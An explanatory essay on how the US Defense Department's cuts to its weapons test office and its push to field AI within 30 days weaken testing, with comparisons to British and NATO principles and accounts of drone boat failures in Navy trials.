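In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes the effects that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in June 2026. Staffing had risen back to 45 positions by September 2025. The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year, after staying between 237 and 266 since 2021. The office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes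 on a fast purchasing route, and its staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests.

Some of the fall came from programmes finishing testing, merging or ending. The auditors found a risk of undetected faults but no confirmed case of one reaching troops. However, the staff reported gaps in their knowledge of electronic warfare, which includes jamming. A tester who doesn't know what a modern jammer can do will have trouble designing a realistic trial against one.

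The office also took its annual reports off its public website, and readers now need a department access card to see them. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble profiles of US weaknesses from the reports. That is a real danger, because a list of conditions in which a weapon fails would help an enemy. Critics said the removal was part of a wider effort to reduce oversight, and two members of Congress asked Hegseth to explain it.

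### Thirty days to field a new model

A strategy that Hegseth signed on 9 January set a much faster pace for AI (Department of War, 2026). It calls for the latest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release and makes this a main criterion for buying them. It lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to fielding, and sets up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. The board therefore can't cancel the operational tests that Congress requires. Directive 3000.09 is a department policy rather than a law, so it is less clear how far the board can waive its requirements.

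A 30-day limit leaves little time to demonstrate a low failure rate. To show that a model fails in fewer than one case in 200, testers would need to run about 20 independent trials a day with no failures, then start again with the next model. Testing could begin earlier if companies shared their models before release. The limit also covers very different uses. Thirty days may be plenty for office work, where an error in a meeting summary does little harm and is easy to correct, but the same strategy includes AI agents for managing battles.

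Hegseth argues for speed because he sees military AI as a race. He wrote in the strategy that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

In a memo signed in September 2026, Hegseth directed the department's leaders to remove obstacles that slow the fielding of defences against drones, and asked commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). He likewise called barriers in testing "operational risks" in remarks reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

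An invented example shows when this reasoning works. Suppose drones destroy four supply trucks a month. A barely tested jammer would cut the losses to two, and three more months of testing and repairs would cut them to one. If the army waits for the improved jammer, it loses 12 trucks in the first three months and one a month after that. If it fields the jammer now and never improves it, it loses two a month, so either plan loses 18 trucks over nine months. If it fields the jammer now and keeps testing and repairing it, it loses only 12 over the same period.

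The counter-drone memo allows something close to this last plan. When tests indicate a low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim or time-limited approvals while the longer work continues. Unforeseen conditions are also an argument for speed, because opponents change their methods and some failures will come to light only in the field. A system that spends two years in testing may be ready for methods that opponents no longer use.

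The example depends on the early jammer reducing losses. If it also blocked the convoy's own radios and losses rose to six trucks a month, the convoy would lose 18 trucks in three months of early use, instead of the 12 it would lose by waiting. A short test with the radios switched on would reveal the interference. People can learn from field use only if someone records the failures and has time to investigate them, and the test office now has fewer people to do that.

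Reusing test results carries a similar risk. Under the counter-drone memo, a service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This saves time when conditions are the same. But a jammer that passed in an empty desert may behave differently in a port full of civilian radio signals, and someone has to recognise the new location as a material change.

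Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the old barriers needed to go, but they object that the department did not also build up its capacity to evaluate AI, even as it raised the number of companies cleared to supply frontier models to its most secret networks from one to eight. They add that it missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority projects. They argue that users will lose trust in a model whose faults nobody has identified and stop using it, so hurried testing could slow adoption. Congress has supplied part of the missing capacity. Courtney, in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, notes that the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires assessment teams and protected environments for trying out AI.

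The next dispute may be over who does the testing. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants the new command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a joint task force that would handle operational testing, training and deployment together, and a Senate proposal for a similar command with its own authority over operational tests. Having testers work alongside users shortens the time between finding a fault and fixing it, but the people who judge a system may then be the ones under pressure to deploy it.

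### British and NATO practice

Allied countries' written rules are similar. NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, call for testing within well-defined uses throughout a system's life, and the American principles reproduced in Directive 3000.09 use nearly the same words. The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, goes a little further by calling for continued checks on reliability, particularly when a system learns or enters a new context. A 2024 directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, turned the British principles into requirements for the whole ministry.

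The British wording suits unforeseen conditions better than a promise to test within defined uses, but someone still has to notice that the context is new. Neither set of principles states an acceptable failure rate, which makes it hard to use them to compare how strictly each country tests.

### Drone boats off California

In August 2025, Reuters reported on a US Navy trial the month before in which a drone boat stalled and another ran into its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. The companies Saronic and BlackSea had built the boats. In another trial some weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' systems and outside control software.

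The Pentagon paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of that software. Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the accidents, while L3Harris defended the safety of its product.

The collision looks like a new combination of two known problems, a stalled boat and an obstacle ahead. Separate trials of each company's boat could easily miss what happens when one stops in the other's path. Stopping is a common fallback for a machine in difficulty, but here the stationary boat became a hazard to the one behind.

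The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats had stopped during another Navy exercise off California that May, when Anduril's software rejected their instructions. Navy personnel later warned of a risk to life. Anduril replied that frequent failure is a normal part of developing technology quickly.

Anduril's reply is somewhat persuasive, because trials are meant to find faults, and a boat that stops in an exercise does less harm than one that stops in battle. Figures would make it more persuasive. The press accounts don't give the number of successful runs or the conditions, so nobody outside the programme can tell whether the boats became more reliable or the trials became easier.
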